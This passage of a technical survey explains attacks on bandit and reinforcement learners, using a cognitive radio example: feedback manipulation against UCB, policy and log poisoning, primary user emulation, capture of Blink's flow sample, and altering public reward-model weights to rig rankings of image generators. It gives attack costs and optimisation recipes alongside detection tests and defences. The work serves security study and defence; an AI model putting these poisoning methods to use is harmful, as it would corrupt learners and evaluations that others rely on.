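Jun and colleagues found that larger margins reduce the total amount by which an attacker must change the feedback, but they left open how small that total could get when the attacker does not know how long the learner will run. Zuo (2020) answered this for UCB in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*. Zuo's attacker increases the margin exponentially each time the learner tries the same non-target option. UCB's bonus grows only like the square root of ln *t*, so the margin overtakes it after roughly ½ ln ln *T* tries. For a million rounds, this is about 1.3, or at most two tries.

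The total cost then grows like the square root of log *T*, ignoring smaller factors. Zuo compared the two attacks on a learner whose better option had an average reward 1 higher than the other's, with noise of 0.1. Over a million rounds, Jun and colleagues' attack cost 129.4 and Zuo's cost 2.4. The learner tried the better option only once.

Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do substantially better. To make UCB abandon an option, the attacker has to push the option's average down far enough to outweigh its bonus, which is large when the option has been tried only a few times. This lower limit describes how the required manipulation grows, and it is weak at small scales. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020), an expansion of the same work, gives a version of the limit that is negative for the running example and so rules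 out no attack.

The expanded version also covers Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each option from a bell curve around that option's average, and picks the option with the highest value. The curve narrows as the option is tried more often. The attack cost is as low as for UCB. Against ε-greedy, however, the cost must grow at least as fast as log *T*, because ε-greedy explores at random. It keeps returning to an option however bad the results look, and the attacker has to alter the feedback each time.

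Zuo's attack is better suited to someone who can edit a database than to someone with a jammer. Even when the better option led by only 0.1, the attack subtracted about 1.3 from a single reward. The jammer in the running example can subtract at most 0.40 from each reward. With that limit, strong encryption never looks more than 0.25 worse than weak encryption, so UCB returns to it about log *T* times, as in the table above.

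### Detecting the change

A learner can also detect large, sudden cuts to its rewards. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a test for them. After *n* results, an option's running average should lie within $\beta(n)$ of its true average, so each running average defines an interval that should contain the true average. If the intervals for one option have no point in common, the learner concludes that somebody has altered its rewards. When nobody has, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most a level the learner sets, such as 5%.

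This test makes some attacks infeasible. When the learner tries its first option, the attacker has seen no results and does not know how much to subtract, so a good first result stays on record. If that result beats the target's true average by more than $\beta(1)$, the attacker cannot later make the option look worse than the target without triggering the test. Wang, Wang and Wang proved that, in this case, any attack on UCB or ε-greedy that escapes detection will very probably fail. If the first result leads by less than $\beta(1)$, they give a stealthy attack that succeeds at a cost that still grows like log *T*.

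In simulations of learners with 10 and 30 options, the test usually caught Jun and colleagues' attack before the learner had chosen the target many times. The stealthy attack ran to the end of the simulations.

In the running example, the noise is 0.1, which makes the threshold $\beta(1)$ equal to 0.31. Strong encryption leads by only 0.15, less than the threshold, so a typical first result would not protect the radio. If the noise were 0.04, the threshold would drop to about 0.12 and the test would usually help.

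Even then, the protection depends on the attacker's initial ignorance. For each option except the first, the stealthy attack subtracts the same amount from every result, so the intervals move down together and still overlap. A jammer that has decided beforehand to spoil strong encryption can do this from the first trial. The radio's records then show a configuration that has performed badly throughout, with no change in its results.

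Drift can cause the opposite problem, a false alarm, because the test assumes that each option's true average stays fixed. Moving a radio to another room, for example, could trigger one. Wang, Wang and Wang leave open what a learner should do after an alarm, although they mention that it could restart its estimates.

### Teaching a whole policy

In a bandit problem, a choice affects only the current reward, but in reinforcement learning it also affects the learner's next state. For example, transmitting at full power now leaves a radio with less battery later. The learner therefore needs a *policy*, which specifies an action for every state. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) worked out how an attacker can make a learner adopt a policy the attacker has chosen.

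The attacker first designs a false environment that differs as little as possible from the real one, but where the target policy earns more per step than every other policy by some margin. While the learner is training, the attacker replaces the real feedback with feedback from the false environment. The attacker can alter the rewards or which state follows each action.

Designing that environment looks hopeless at first, because even 10 states with 4 actions each allow more than a million policies. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state, of which there are 30. To make one of those deviations unattractive, it is enough to lower the reward for the deviating action by

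$$\frac{\text{gain from deviating} + \text{margin}}{\text{share of time spent in that state}}$$

where both the gain and the share of time describe the policy that deviates. Suppose a deviation would raise the average reward by 0.05 per step, the attacker wants a margin of 0.01, and the learner would spend 20% of its time in that state. The attacker subtracts 0.06 ÷ 0.2 = 0.3. Since this happens in a fifth of all steps, the average falls by 0.06, which cancels the gain and leaves the margin. States that the learner rarely visits need larger cuts.

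The attacker makes these cuts only to rewards for actions that depart from the target policy. As in the bandit problem, the attacker therefore needs to intervene only when the learner deviates, and a learner with low regret deviates in a shrinking share of steps. A suitable set of false rewards always exists, but altering the transitions between states is harder and sometimes impossible.

The attacker does not need to know the learning algorithm, only that its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. But the attacker must know the real environment completely, including every reward and transition probability, which is much more than Jun and colleagues required. The theory also assumes every policy keeps visiting every state. Rakhsha and colleagues report simulations that support their results. The jammers in the base-station experiments lacked this complete knowledge of the environment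 and learned from the effects of their own interference, but they were trying to cause failures, which is easier than teaching a particular policy.

### Before or after the choice

The attackers in all these theorems see the learner's choice before they alter its result. In another line of research, on bandits with *corruption*, the attacker must decide in each round how to change every option's reward before the learner chooses one. The size of the attack in a round is the largest of these changes, whether or not the learner picked that option.

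Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, compared an attacker that sees the learner's choice with one that must commit first. The first needs to alter the feedback only when the learner picks something other than the target. The second must be ready to spoil the better option in every round. In the running example, it would have to prepare a cut of more than 0.15 a million times, for a total above 150,000, which is about as much as the radio would lose. The attacker that sees the choice does the same damage with cuts totalling between 8 and 99, according to the table.

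A learner can defend itself better against an attacker that must commit before seeing the learner's choice, largely because the learner can choose at random. The attacker then can't know the choice until it is too late to respond. An attacker that moves second sees the choice before acting, so robust algorithms that rely on random choice lose their protection against it.

For the attacker that moves second, there is a general rule: it can make any learner lose an amount proportional to *T* by spending about as much as the learner's own regret when nobody attacks. A learner with regret near log *T* is therefore very cheap to mislead, and it can raise the price only by accepting more regret in peaceful conditions. Wang, Zuo and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most about

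$$\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$$

where *C* is an attack cost that the learner does not know in advance. This guarantee becomes useless once *C* reaches about the square root of *T*, or 1,000 in a million rounds. Under corruption, an attacker needs a budget proportional to *T* to do comparable harm. A learner that knows an upper limit on *C* can do better by widening its margins of error to match. Its regret is then about log *T* plus *KC*, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid the *KC* part.

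Zuo takes the same trade-off further. Zuo's learners are designed to collect a fixed share of the best possible reward, such as 99%, instead of minimising regret. They achieve this against any attacker whose total cost grows more slowly than *T*. Giving up 1% of the reward in every round is a large loss by the standards of ordinary bandit algorithms, which lose almost nothing per round in the long run.

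A fast jammer can read the rate in a Wi-Fi packet's header and then jam the rest of that packet. A slower jammer has to commit before the packet begins, so the radio gets some protection by choosing its configuration at random. It loses that protection if it keeps one configuration for many packets in a row, because the jammer can then predict the next packet's configuration from the previous one.

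## Why observing once and searching offline blocks the attack

Every attack described so far changes the result of running a configuration. Random choices and wider error margins can make such changes harder, but a radio that chooses by trial always produces results that an attacker can change. A radio can avoid this problem by choosing its configuration without running trials.

After describing the objective function attack, Clancy and Goergen write that it works only on a radio that optimises online. They say that radios that observe the environment once and then search offline "assume independence of their observations and configuration, and consequently are immune to these attacks". They give no proof or experiment, so the claim depends entirely on the reasoning behind it.

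### Steering and jamming

The immunity covers only attacks that steer the radio by interfering with its trials. An attacker can still jam the link. Suppose the observe-once radio has chosen fast modulation with strong encryption, and an attacker jams that configuration as before. The link slows and the radio's real score drops from 0.79 to 0.615, but the radio keeps its strong encryption because it never compares the real score with anything.

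An online radio in the same position would switch to weak encryption and score 0.64. By its own objective function, this is slightly better than the observe-once radio does while the jammer stays. When the jammer leaves, the observe-once radio immediately returns to 0.79, but the online radio may be stuck at 0.64.

A jammer that attacks only strong encryption makes the radio's conditions depend on its configuration, so the independence assumption is false. The attacker still can't steer the radio, because the radio calculates as if the assumption were true. However, the false assumption can lead the radio to choose a worse configuration.

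### One reading for every configuration

Clancy and Goergen argue in words only, and the notation and derivation here are not theirs. Let $y(c)$ be the result that configuration *c* would produce without an attacker, and let $a(c)$ be the attacker's change to it, which is negative for jamming. An online radio that has tried everything picks the configuration with the highest value of

$$f\big(c,\; y(c)+a(c)\big)$$

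An attacker who recognises the current configuration can choose $a(c)$ separately for each one. With strong enough jamming, the attacker can make any of the four configurations in the running example score highest. Slow modulation with weak encryption has the lowest score in the original table, 0.44, but it would come first if the attacker completely blocked the other three, because none of them would then score more than 0.39.

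An observe-once radio takes a reading *e* of its environment, which the attacker may have changed to some false reading $e'$. A model *m* then predicts the result of each configuration, and the radio picks the one with the highest value of

$$f\big(c,\; m(c,e')\big)$$

In the online case, the attacker could choose a different change $a(c)$ for each configuration $c$. Offline, the independence assumption means that the altered reading $e'$ is the same for every configuration, and the model computes all the scores from it.

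Let *E* be the set of readings that the attacker can make the radio's sensors produce, including the true one. The configurations that the attacker can induce are then

$$I=\bigcup_{e'\in E}\;\arg\max_{c}\; f\big(c,\; m(c,e')\big)$$

The set *I* consists of the best configuration for each reading in *E*. A configuration that is worse than some other configuration for every reading in *E* is not in *I*, so no false reading can make the radio choose it.

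The designer knows *f* and *m*, and can work out *I* before the radio is switched on. Clancy and Goergen similarly suggest listing every possible state of a policy radio and checking formally that its rules never lead to a bad one, as cryptographers do for network protocols. An attacker who knows the rules can make the same calculation, and Clancy and Goergen point out that one who does not know them can infer them by feeding the radio varied inputs and observing its reactions. This knowledge helps the attacker find the most harmful configuration in *I*, but does not add any configurations to the set.

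### The radio under a false noise reading

To see what *I* looks like, give the running example a slightly better slow modulation, with a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.4. The model predicts that rate at any noise level. For fast modulation, it predicts 0.8 in low noise and 0.2 in high noise. The security level does not affect either rate. With the original weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the predicted scores are:

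| Modulation | Security level | Score in low noise | Score in high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Weak | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Slow | Strong | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Fast | Weak | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Fast | Strong | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The radio picks fast and strong in low noise, and slow and strong in high noise. An attacker who can fake either reading can choose between those two configurations but cannot induce the other two. Intermediate readings don't help, because the radio still picks one of the same two, switching from fast to slow modulation when the predicted rate for fast modulation falls below 0.5.

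Strong encryption scores 0.15 higher than weak encryption in every pair of rows, at every noise level. The reading affects the score only through *R*, which is the same for both security levels, so it cancels when the radio compares them. Strong encryption therefore wins whatever the reading, and the designer doesn't need to know what the attacker's equipment can do. It also wins under any weights that give security some value, whereas the online radio was safe only if its weights favoured security heavily enough to outweigh a total loss of data.

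The attacker can still do damage by making a quiet channel look noisy. The radio then uses slow modulation and scores 0.64 instead of 0.79. This is the same 0.15 loss it would suffer if feedback manipulation pushed it into weak encryption, but here the radio loses speed and keeps its secrecy, and the attacker can't choose which of the two the radio loses.

The table also illustrates Clancy and Goergen's remark that, in theory, such a radio needs no learning engine. One rule reproduces everything this radio does: always use strong encryption, and use fast modulation whenever the predicted rate is above 0.5. We can write this rule only because the model already describes how noise and modulation affect the rate. In *A Survey on Machine-Learning Techniques in Cognitive Radios*, Bkassiny, Li and Jayaweera (2013) argue that learning becomes necessary when it isn't known precisely how a system's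 inputs affect its outputs. They argue that this is common in radios with many adjustable settings, because the settings interact and no simple formula may cover them all. Clancy and Goergen's remark may therefore not hold for such radios in practice.

### What "once" has to mean

A radio that measured its environment only once would be of little use, so real systems measure again from time to time, which gives the attacker a new opportunity. Suppose the radio takes a new reading every minute, and the attacker fakes high noise whenever the radio is using fast modulation but leaves the reading alone otherwise. The radio will switch to slow modulation, measure low noise a minute later, switch back, and keep alternating.

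The reading now depends on the configuration, so the independence assumption fails, but the radio still never drops its strong encryption. Each search scores all four configurations from a single reading, so it still selects one in *I*. This holds for any number of searches.

The protection would disappear if the radio took a separate reading for each candidate configuration while running it. The attacker could then fake high noise for some candidates and not others, regaining separate control over the reading for each configuration. Even with an excellent model, the radio could still be open to the original attack.

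The same reasoning applies to the malicious behaviour attack, in which a radio learns to transmit over a licensed user. Clancy and Goergen explain how an attacker could hide the jamming from the radio's sensors. Many radios split their signal across parallel subcarriers and reserve a few for pilot tones, which the receiver uses to synchronise. A plain, steady signal on the pilot tones prevents synchronisation, so no data gets through, but is unlikely to trigger the sensors that look for other users.

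Under this attack, an observe-once radio would detect a free channel, predict a good data rate and transmit, but nothing would get through. It would keep failing, but it would never learn to disturb the licensed user. The radio's one reading would still be accurate because the attacker hides the jamming from the sensors.

### When encryption slows the link

The attacker could not influence the security level because the model gave the same data rate for weak and strong encryption. Suppose instead that strong encryption takes up some of the link's capacity. If it always reduces the data rate by 0.1, its lead over weak encryption shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10 but is still the same at every noise level, so the attacker gains nothing.

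A cost that varies with the reading is more dangerous. Suppose strong encryption halves whatever rate the modulation would otherwise achieve. The scores become:

| Modulation | Security level | Score in low noise | Score in high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Weak | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Slow | Strong | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Fast | Weak | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Fast | Strong | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The radio now selects fast modulation with weak encryption on a quiet channel, and slow modulation with strong encryption on a noisy one, so weak encryption has entered *I*. If the attacker makes a noisy channel look quiet, the radio gives up strong encryption without getting the higher speed, and its real score falls from 0.515 to 0.34. An attacker who is the source of the noise can do this just by pausing while the radio takes its measurement.

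The designer can test for this using the jamming inequality, which shows that, with these weights, the radio will give up at most 0.3 of data rate for the stronger encryption. The radio can choose weak encryption only at a reading where the model predicts that strong encryption would lower the data rate by more than 0.3. The predicted loss is 0.4 for fast modulation on a quiet channel, 0.25 for slow modulation, and 0.1 for fast modulation on a noisy channel, so only the first exceeds the limit. An attacker can cause a large enough loss in an online radio by jamming it. Against an observe-once radio, the attacker has to find a reading at which the model already predicts such a loss, and there may be none.

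### Engines that search a model

The engine that Newman and colleagues simulated is close to the pure form of an observe-once radio. It combines three scores, each between 0 and 1. In the version for a single carrier, they are

$$\text{power: } 1-\frac{P}{P_{\max}} \qquad \text{errors: } 1-\frac{\log_{10} 0.5}{\log_{10} p} \qquad \text{rate: } \frac{\log_2 M}{\log_2 M_{\max}}$$

Here *P* is the transmit power, *p* is the predicted share of wrong bits, and *M* is the number of different symbols in the modulation. The error score is 0 when half the bits are wrong, which is no better than guessing, and approaches 1 as errors disappear. The paper mistakenly swaps the labels of the power and error scores.

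The noise reading affects only *p*, so a false reading can change a configuration's total by no more than the weight on errors. Newman and colleagues did not study attackers, but this limit follows from their formulas. Their "low power" weighting puts 0.05 on errors and 0.15 on rate. Dropping from the fastest modulation, with 1,024 symbols, to one with 16 symbols lowers the rate score from 1 to 0.4 and the total by 0.09. A false noise reading can offset at most 0.05 of that loss, so an attacker could never push this radio down to the 16-symbol modulation. In the "emergency" weighting, errors have a weight of 0.80, so a false noise reading could largely determine which configuration the radio chooses.

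The low-power radio resists false reports of noise because it gives little weight to noise, so it would also keep the fastest modulation on a channel that really was too noisy for that modulation.

The engine also shows how feedback can get into a system that seems to have none. Newman and colleagues list three sensed inputs: the noise power, the signal-to-noise ratio, and the error rate of the current configuration. The error rate is feedback because it is the result of a trial. Their scoring formulas don't need this measurement, since they calculate each candidate's error rate from power, noise and modulation. If a designer used it anyway, the attacker could influence the scores by jamming the current configuration.

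Neither this engine nor the one that Rondeau and colleagues tested in 2004 chose an encryption level. Newman and colleagues left encryption out because they wanted settings that a radio might change every few minutes, and they expected encryption to change over hours. Rondeau and colleagues mentioned it only as a possible future addition. The two engines show that offline search can run a radio, but not whether it protects the security level.

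The formula for *I* also holds only if the search finds the best configuration, which a genetic algorithm may not do. In their 2004 simulations, Rondeau and colleagues ran the same search twice, with the same weights and interfering Wi-Fi channels. One run found a setting with no errors. The other chose the same centre frequency but too wide a signal, and 12% of the bits were wrong. A search like this can occasionally choose a configuration outside *I*, although the attacker does not control which one. With four configurations, the radio can avoid this problem by checking them all.

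### How memory and correction let feedback back in

Virginia Tech's later engine shows why designers find it hard to keep results out. *Optimization, Learning, and Decision Making in a Cognitive Engine* (Rondeau, Le and colleagues, 2006) describes an engine that combines a genetic search, which scores candidates by communications theory, with a memory of past cases. Each case records a problem, the action the radio took and the result. For a new problem, the engine scores each past case by multiplying its similarity to the problem by the usefulness of its result. If the highest-scoring case is good enough, the engine can skip the search.

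Choosing from remembered scores saves time, but it lets an attacker influence the choice by manipulating feedback. Suppose the memory holds two cases from the same quiet channel, one with strong encryption and a score of 0.615, and one with weak encryption and a score of 0.64. If a jammer caused the lower score, the engine will choose weak encryption whenever it recognises that channel.

*Cognitive Radio and Networking Research at Virginia Tech* (MacKenzie, Reed and colleagues, 2009) describes a safer use for the same memory, in which the engine starts its genetic search from the actions in the best cases. If the search scores those actions with the model rather than with past results, a spoiled case can waste time or exclude a good starting point, but it cannot lower the score of strong encryption.

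In the group's 2004 demonstration, memory helped the engine against a familiar jammer. MacKenzie and colleagues report that the team set up a video link and turned on a jammer, and the engine adjusted the radios to reduce the damage. When the same jammer appeared again, the engine reused its earlier adjustments. The demonstration does not show what would happen if a jammer timed its jamming to fill that memory with false results.

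Errors in the model are another reason to use feedback. Two of the modulations on Rondeau and colleagues' software radios should in theory have had the same error rate, but one performed worse in practice. The group planned to correct such differences by feeding measured error rates back into the model. The engine would not have to identify why the radio had done worse than predicted.

An attacker could exploit that by jamming one modulation whenever the radio used it, which would make the engine "correct" its predictions for that modulation alone. The predicted result would then contain its own $a(c)$, and the attacker could steer the radio even though its final step was still nominally an offline search. *Cognitive Radio Engine Design for Link Adaptation* (2010), another Virginia Tech work, goes further in this direction, with an engine that relies on counts of successes and failures.

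### Trying everything first and then stopping

An observe-once radio stops gathering information before it chooses, but stopping early is not what protects it. A radio that uses *explore-then-commit*, as bandit theorists call the strategy of trying every configuration for a fixed period and then keeping the best, also stops early and is still vulnerable to the attack.

For example, a radio might choose between strong and weak encryption with fast modulation, which score 0.79 and 0.64 on a clean channel. It tries each 100 times, with noise of 0.1 in each result, and then commits to the one with the higher average. If an attacker subtracts 0.20 from every result with strong encryption, lowering their average to about 0.59, the radio will commit to weak encryption more than 99.9% of the time.

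The attacker has to change the score by a total of 100 × 0.20 = 20 points, and can leave after 200 transmissions. This total stops growing once the trials end, unlike the total needed to mislead UCB. If the radio then makes a million transmissions, it loses nearly 150,000 points. It cannot recover, because it never tries strong encryption again.

A longer trial period makes the attack harder, but it increases the radio's own losses by about as much. The attacker has to remove slightly more than 0.15 from each trial of strong encryption. When nobody attacks, the radio loses 0.15 on each trial of weak encryption. With 10,000 trials of each, the attacker has to remove a little over 1,500 in total, and the radio loses 1,500 if there is no attack.

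Explore-then-commit and observe-once both fix their choice early. Explore-then-commit bases that choice on a separate result for each configuration, and an attacker could have interfered with some of these results and not others. Observe-once uses a single reading that applies to all configurations.

Where the trials happen therefore matters more than when they end. Clancy and Goergen advise that a radio that cannot keep learning should learn in "a truly controlled environment", with outside auditors to confirm that no hostile signals are present. In a shielded laboratory, $a(c)$ is zero for every configuration, so explore-then-commit is as safe from feedback manipulation as a calculation from theory.

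Laboratory results hold only for the conditions tested, so the engineers would have to repeat the trials at many noise levels and store the results in a table. In the field, the radio would measure the noise once, look up the predicted rate of each configuration, and choose. This is still an observe-once radio, but its model comes from experiment instead of a formula. The engineers could run as many trials as they liked in the laboratory, where the attacker could not alter the results.

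## When the observation itself is false

A shielded laboratory can keep an attacker away from a radio's model, but in the field the radio still has to measure noise. An attacker there can distort the measurement without knowing which configuration the radio is using.

A false reading can still only make the radio choose a configuration from *I*, the set of configurations that are best under some possible reading. This limit is useful only if the radio can tolerate every configuration in *I*, but some radios need a response that does harm when the reading is false.

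### Imitating a licensed transmitter

A radio that borrows a licensed channel has to leave when the licence holder, called the *primary user*, starts transmitting. In *primary user emulation*, an attacker imitates the primary user's signal closely enough to trigger the radio's detector. Every borrowing radio in range then leaves, and the attacker has the channel to itself.

A radio should leave when the reading is true, so the designer can't remove that response from the rules. Clancy and Goergen accept that no policy can protect a simple radio from this attack, so the defence has to come from better sensing.

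Sensing is hard to secure because the borrowing radio and the licensed system do not communicate. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks*, explain that authentication and similar protections need an agreement between transmitter and receiver. Borrowing radios have to manage without significant changes to the licensed system, so a television mast will not prove its identity to them. The simplest sensor, an energy detector, adds up the power of *N* received samples,

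$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}|r(t)|^2$$

and reports a primary user if the total exceeds a threshold. It can't distinguish a television signal from noise, so the attacker does not even need a good imitation. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but the radio would then miss weak licensed signals, and the attacker could simply transmit with more power.

A signal's location is a better test. Clancy and Goergen describe a method that estimates this location and compares it with the known positions of licensed transmitters. An attacker in a car park can copy a television waveform but can't easily make the signal appear to come from the television mast.

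Radios can also compare their readings. In a cautious implementation of IEEE 802.22, a standard for using idle television channels, the whole network moves to another frequency if one device detects a television signal. The attacker then has to fool only one device. With a majority vote among nine radios, the attacker would have to fool five, although a fake signal strong enough for all nine to detect would still succeed.

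Voting also allows radios to send false reports. Zhang, Ding and colleagues describe two reasons for doing so. A radio may report an idle channel as busy to keep it for itself, or report a busy channel as idle so that the others disrupt the primary user. Radios with poor reception also send wrong reports by mistake, which makes it harder to identify the radios that do so deliberately.

### How long one false reading lasts

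Clancy and Goergen call the effects of primary user emulation "transient", because the radios detect that the channel is idle once the attacker has gone. This holds only if the radios keep checking. Suppose an attacker imitates a television station for one minute. A radio that checks every two seconds returns to the channel within two seconds of the attacker's departure. A radio that surveys its channels once a day may stay off the channel until the next day, and one that surveys them only at installation never returns.

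The attacker has to transmit during 43,200 checks to keep the first radio away for a whole day, but it has to transmit only once to distort the daily survey, if it knows when the survey happens.

Infrequent measurement is dangerous mainly because an attacker can time a false signal to coincide with a check. If false readings instead occur at random and spoil 1% of checks, a radio spends about 1% of its time acting on a false reading, however often it checks. A radio that checks daily makes fewer but longer mistakes than one that checks more often.

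An attacker can also cause a lasting error by changing how the radio interprets its measurements. *Spectrum Sensing Security in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Khawar, 2010) simulates radios that learn to group signals by their features, without labelled examples. The attacker transmits extra signals whose features lie between its own and the primary user's. The classifier then merges the two groups, and the radio mistakes the attacker for a primary user. Frequent measurement does not correct this error, because the radio passes every new reading through the same faulty classifier. The radio has to relearn the groups from clean signals.

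### Capturing Blink's sample

Even a system that measures continuously can fail if an attacker gradually takes over the sample it measures. Blink, a program that runs inside network devices, looks for broken internet paths by watching traffic. When a path breaks, senders stop receiving acknowledgements and retransmit their packets. Blink monitors 64 flows, or connections, for each block of destination addresses. If half of them retransmit, it moves that block's traffic to another path.

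Meier and colleagues show how an attacker can fake such a failure by sending retransmissions from ordinary computers, without setting up a real connection to the destination. The false signal is the same whichever path the traffic takes, and Blink may move the traffic onto a path the attacker controls.

The attacker first has to get 32 of its own flows into the sample. If 5.25% of all flows are malicious, a random sample of 64 contains only three or four of them. But Blink replaces a flow only when it ends or stays inactive for two seconds. In the traffic trace that Meier and colleagues used, a legitimate flow stayed in the sample for 8.37 seconds on average. The attacker keeps its flows active, so they stay until Blink empties the whole sample, which it does every 8.5 minutes. Each time a legitimate flow leaves, a malicious flow has about a 5% chance of taking its place for the rest of that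 period.

Meier and colleagues give the probability that a malicious flow occupies a particular place after *t* seconds as

$$p = 1-(1-0.0525)^{t/8.37}$$

Meier and colleagues report that the attacker captures half the sample after 172 seconds on average, although their formula as printed gives about 108 seconds, and they do not explain the difference. In their 50 simulations of a working version of Blink, with 2,000 legitimate flows and 105 malicious ones, the attacker needed about 200 seconds. All of these times are well within the 8.5 minutes.

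Emptying the sample removes the malicious flows of an attacker who has left. An attacker who stays has to start again each time, but if capturing half the sample takes 172 seconds of each 510-second cycle, the attacker still controls the outcome about two-thirds of the time.

### Editing a log of trials

Some systems learn about the world from a stored log of trials instead of a sensor. *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* (Ma, 2021) describes how malicious users can corrupt such a log by submitting false ratings, and how an insider can do so by editing the files. To avoid detection, the attacker has to keep the changes small and infrequent.

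Besides their online attack, Liu and Shroff studied an attacker who edits a log. Their example is a news website that records readers' clicks during the day and updates its method of choosing articles at night. Just before the update, the attacker changes the rewards logged that day so that the site will choose a target article.

Against ε-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average, the attacker solves this problem:

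$$\min \sum_t \epsilon_t^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde\mu_{\text{target}} \ge \tilde\mu_a+\xi \;\text{ for every other option } a$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the change to the reward in round *t*, $\tilde\mu$ is an option's average after the changes, and $\xi$ is a small margin. Squaring the changes penalises large ones more heavily, so the optimal solution spreads the edit over many records. This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently. It always has a solution if the attacker can change rewards by any amount.

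For example, suppose a radio's log contains 900 results with strong encryption, averaging 0.79, and 100 with weak encryption, averaging 0.64. With a margin of 0.001, the best edit lowers every strong result by about 0.015 and raises every weak result by about 0.136. Both averages end up near 0.775, with weak encryption just ahead. Each weak result changes more because there are fewer of them. A jammer can only lower scores, so it would instead have to lower each of the 900 strong results by 0.151.

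Liu and Shroff adapted the problem to two other learners. For UCB, they added the exploration bonuses to the averages, and for Thompson sampling, they limited the probability that the learner picks anything except the target. Every attack succeeded in 1,000 trials on simulated logs of 1,000 rounds, with five options and noise of 0.1. They measured the size of an edit as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, relative to the same measure of the original rewards. The edits were less than 10% for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling. The edit in the radio example is about 6% by this measure.

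UCB probably needed the smallest edits because it always chooses the option with the highest sum of average reward and exploration bonus. By the end of a log, these sums are nearly equal, so a small change can determine the next choice. The attack guarantees only that next choice, but a site that updates at night keeps the resulting policy all day.

### Poisoning the model behind an offline search

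Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attacked a learner that is more like an observe-once radio. The learner uses a log to build a model of what reward each action brings and which state follows, then searches the model for the best policy without running live trials. But the model's prediction for each action comes from the logged results of that action, so the attacker can alter one prediction without changing the others.

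The attacker has the original log, knows how the learner builds its model, and changes only the rewards. It looks for the smallest edit that makes a target policy better than every alternative by a chosen margin. Ma and colleagues proved that such an edit exists for any target policy if there are finitely many states and actions and the log contains every action in every state.

Their smallest example has two states, A and B. Staying in the current state earns a reward of 1, moving to the other earns 0, and the log has one record of each action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Staying forever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the learner to keep moving, and wants moving to be worth at least 1 more than staying in each state. The best edit swaps the rewards, so that moving earns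 1 and staying earns 0. Moving forever is then worth 10, while staying once and then moving is worth 9. The edit changes four rewards by 1 each, so its size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 2. If the required margin were close to zero, changes half as large would be enough.

The edits were smaller, relative to the rewards, in the larger examples:

| Task | What the attacker taught the learner | Size of the edit | Size of the original rewards |
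|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with one goal | To take a different route | 2.64 | 21.61 |
| Grid with two goals | To go to the more distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 |
| Simulated vehicle | To stop at a different place | 0.73 | 112.94 |

The vehicle's log had 400 records, and the edit was about 0.6% of the size of the rewards. The vehicle's learner models its losses with a quadratic formula, so the attacker can teach it only policies that would be optimal for some formula of that kind. The attacker could also concentrate its edits in a small fraction of the records by minimising the total change instead of the sum of squares.

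### Changing the scores instead of the records

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) describes an attack that changes the formula used to score logged data, but not the data itself. Clancy and Goergen's objective function attack, by contrast, leaves the function unchanged. The paper studies the evaluation of image generators. Each generator is an option in a bandit problem, and the log contains images the generators have already produced. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, rates each image. Evaluators often use reward models whose weights are public on sites such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can study them.

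The attacker can read the log but not edit it, and cannot interfere once the bandit algorithm starts. It looks for the smallest change to the reward model's weights that makes UCB rank another option above the best one. Each round of the planned run adds at least one condition that the new weights must satisfy. If the reward model is a weighted sum of image features, finding this change is again a quadratic program.

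The attack becomes easier as the number of weights grows. Once UCB has tried each of *K* generators once, the attacker must satisfy (*T* − *K*)(*K* − 1) conditions to dictate every remaining choice up to round *T*. With three generators and 100 rounds, that is 194 conditions. Hosseini and colleagues proved that the attacker can satisfy them all if the model has more than 194 weights and the data vary in every direction. Under stronger assumptions, the size of the necessary change shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of weights. They also developed a faster attack that adds a condition only when the best generator is about to win a round.

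On synthetic data, the attacks succeeded every time against UCB and reached a 100% success rate against ε-greedy and explore-then-commit. For a more realistic test, Hosseini and colleagues used five image generators, 30 prompts and 100 random seeds per prompt. They attacked two public reward models by changing only a small subset of the weights. One model rates beauty, and the other rates how well an image matches its prompt. For about 80% of prompts, the success rate was between 90% and 100%. Even large random changes to a reward model left the success rate near the 25% recorded with unaltered weights.

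Two bandit algorithms built to withstand corrupted rewards also failed in every test. With 1,000-dimensional data, the attacker needed weight changes with a total size of about 0.3 to defeat one and 0.2 to defeat the other. These algorithms are designed for an attacker who alters some rewards during the run, but a modified reward model can affect every reward.

The attack depends on the order of the log, because the attacker calculates in advance which images the bandit will see in each round. Hosseini and colleagues found that shuffling the first half of the log before running the bandit greatly reduced the attack's success rate. They call this a partial defence and say a complete one remains an open problem.

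### What robust learning can guarantee

A learner can allow for false records in its log. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who can rewrite a fraction ε of the records in any way. They assumed that rewards and transitions are linear functions of *d* features of each state and action. In the worst case, every learner falls short of the best policy by an amount of order *d*ε, even if the attacker changes only rewards.

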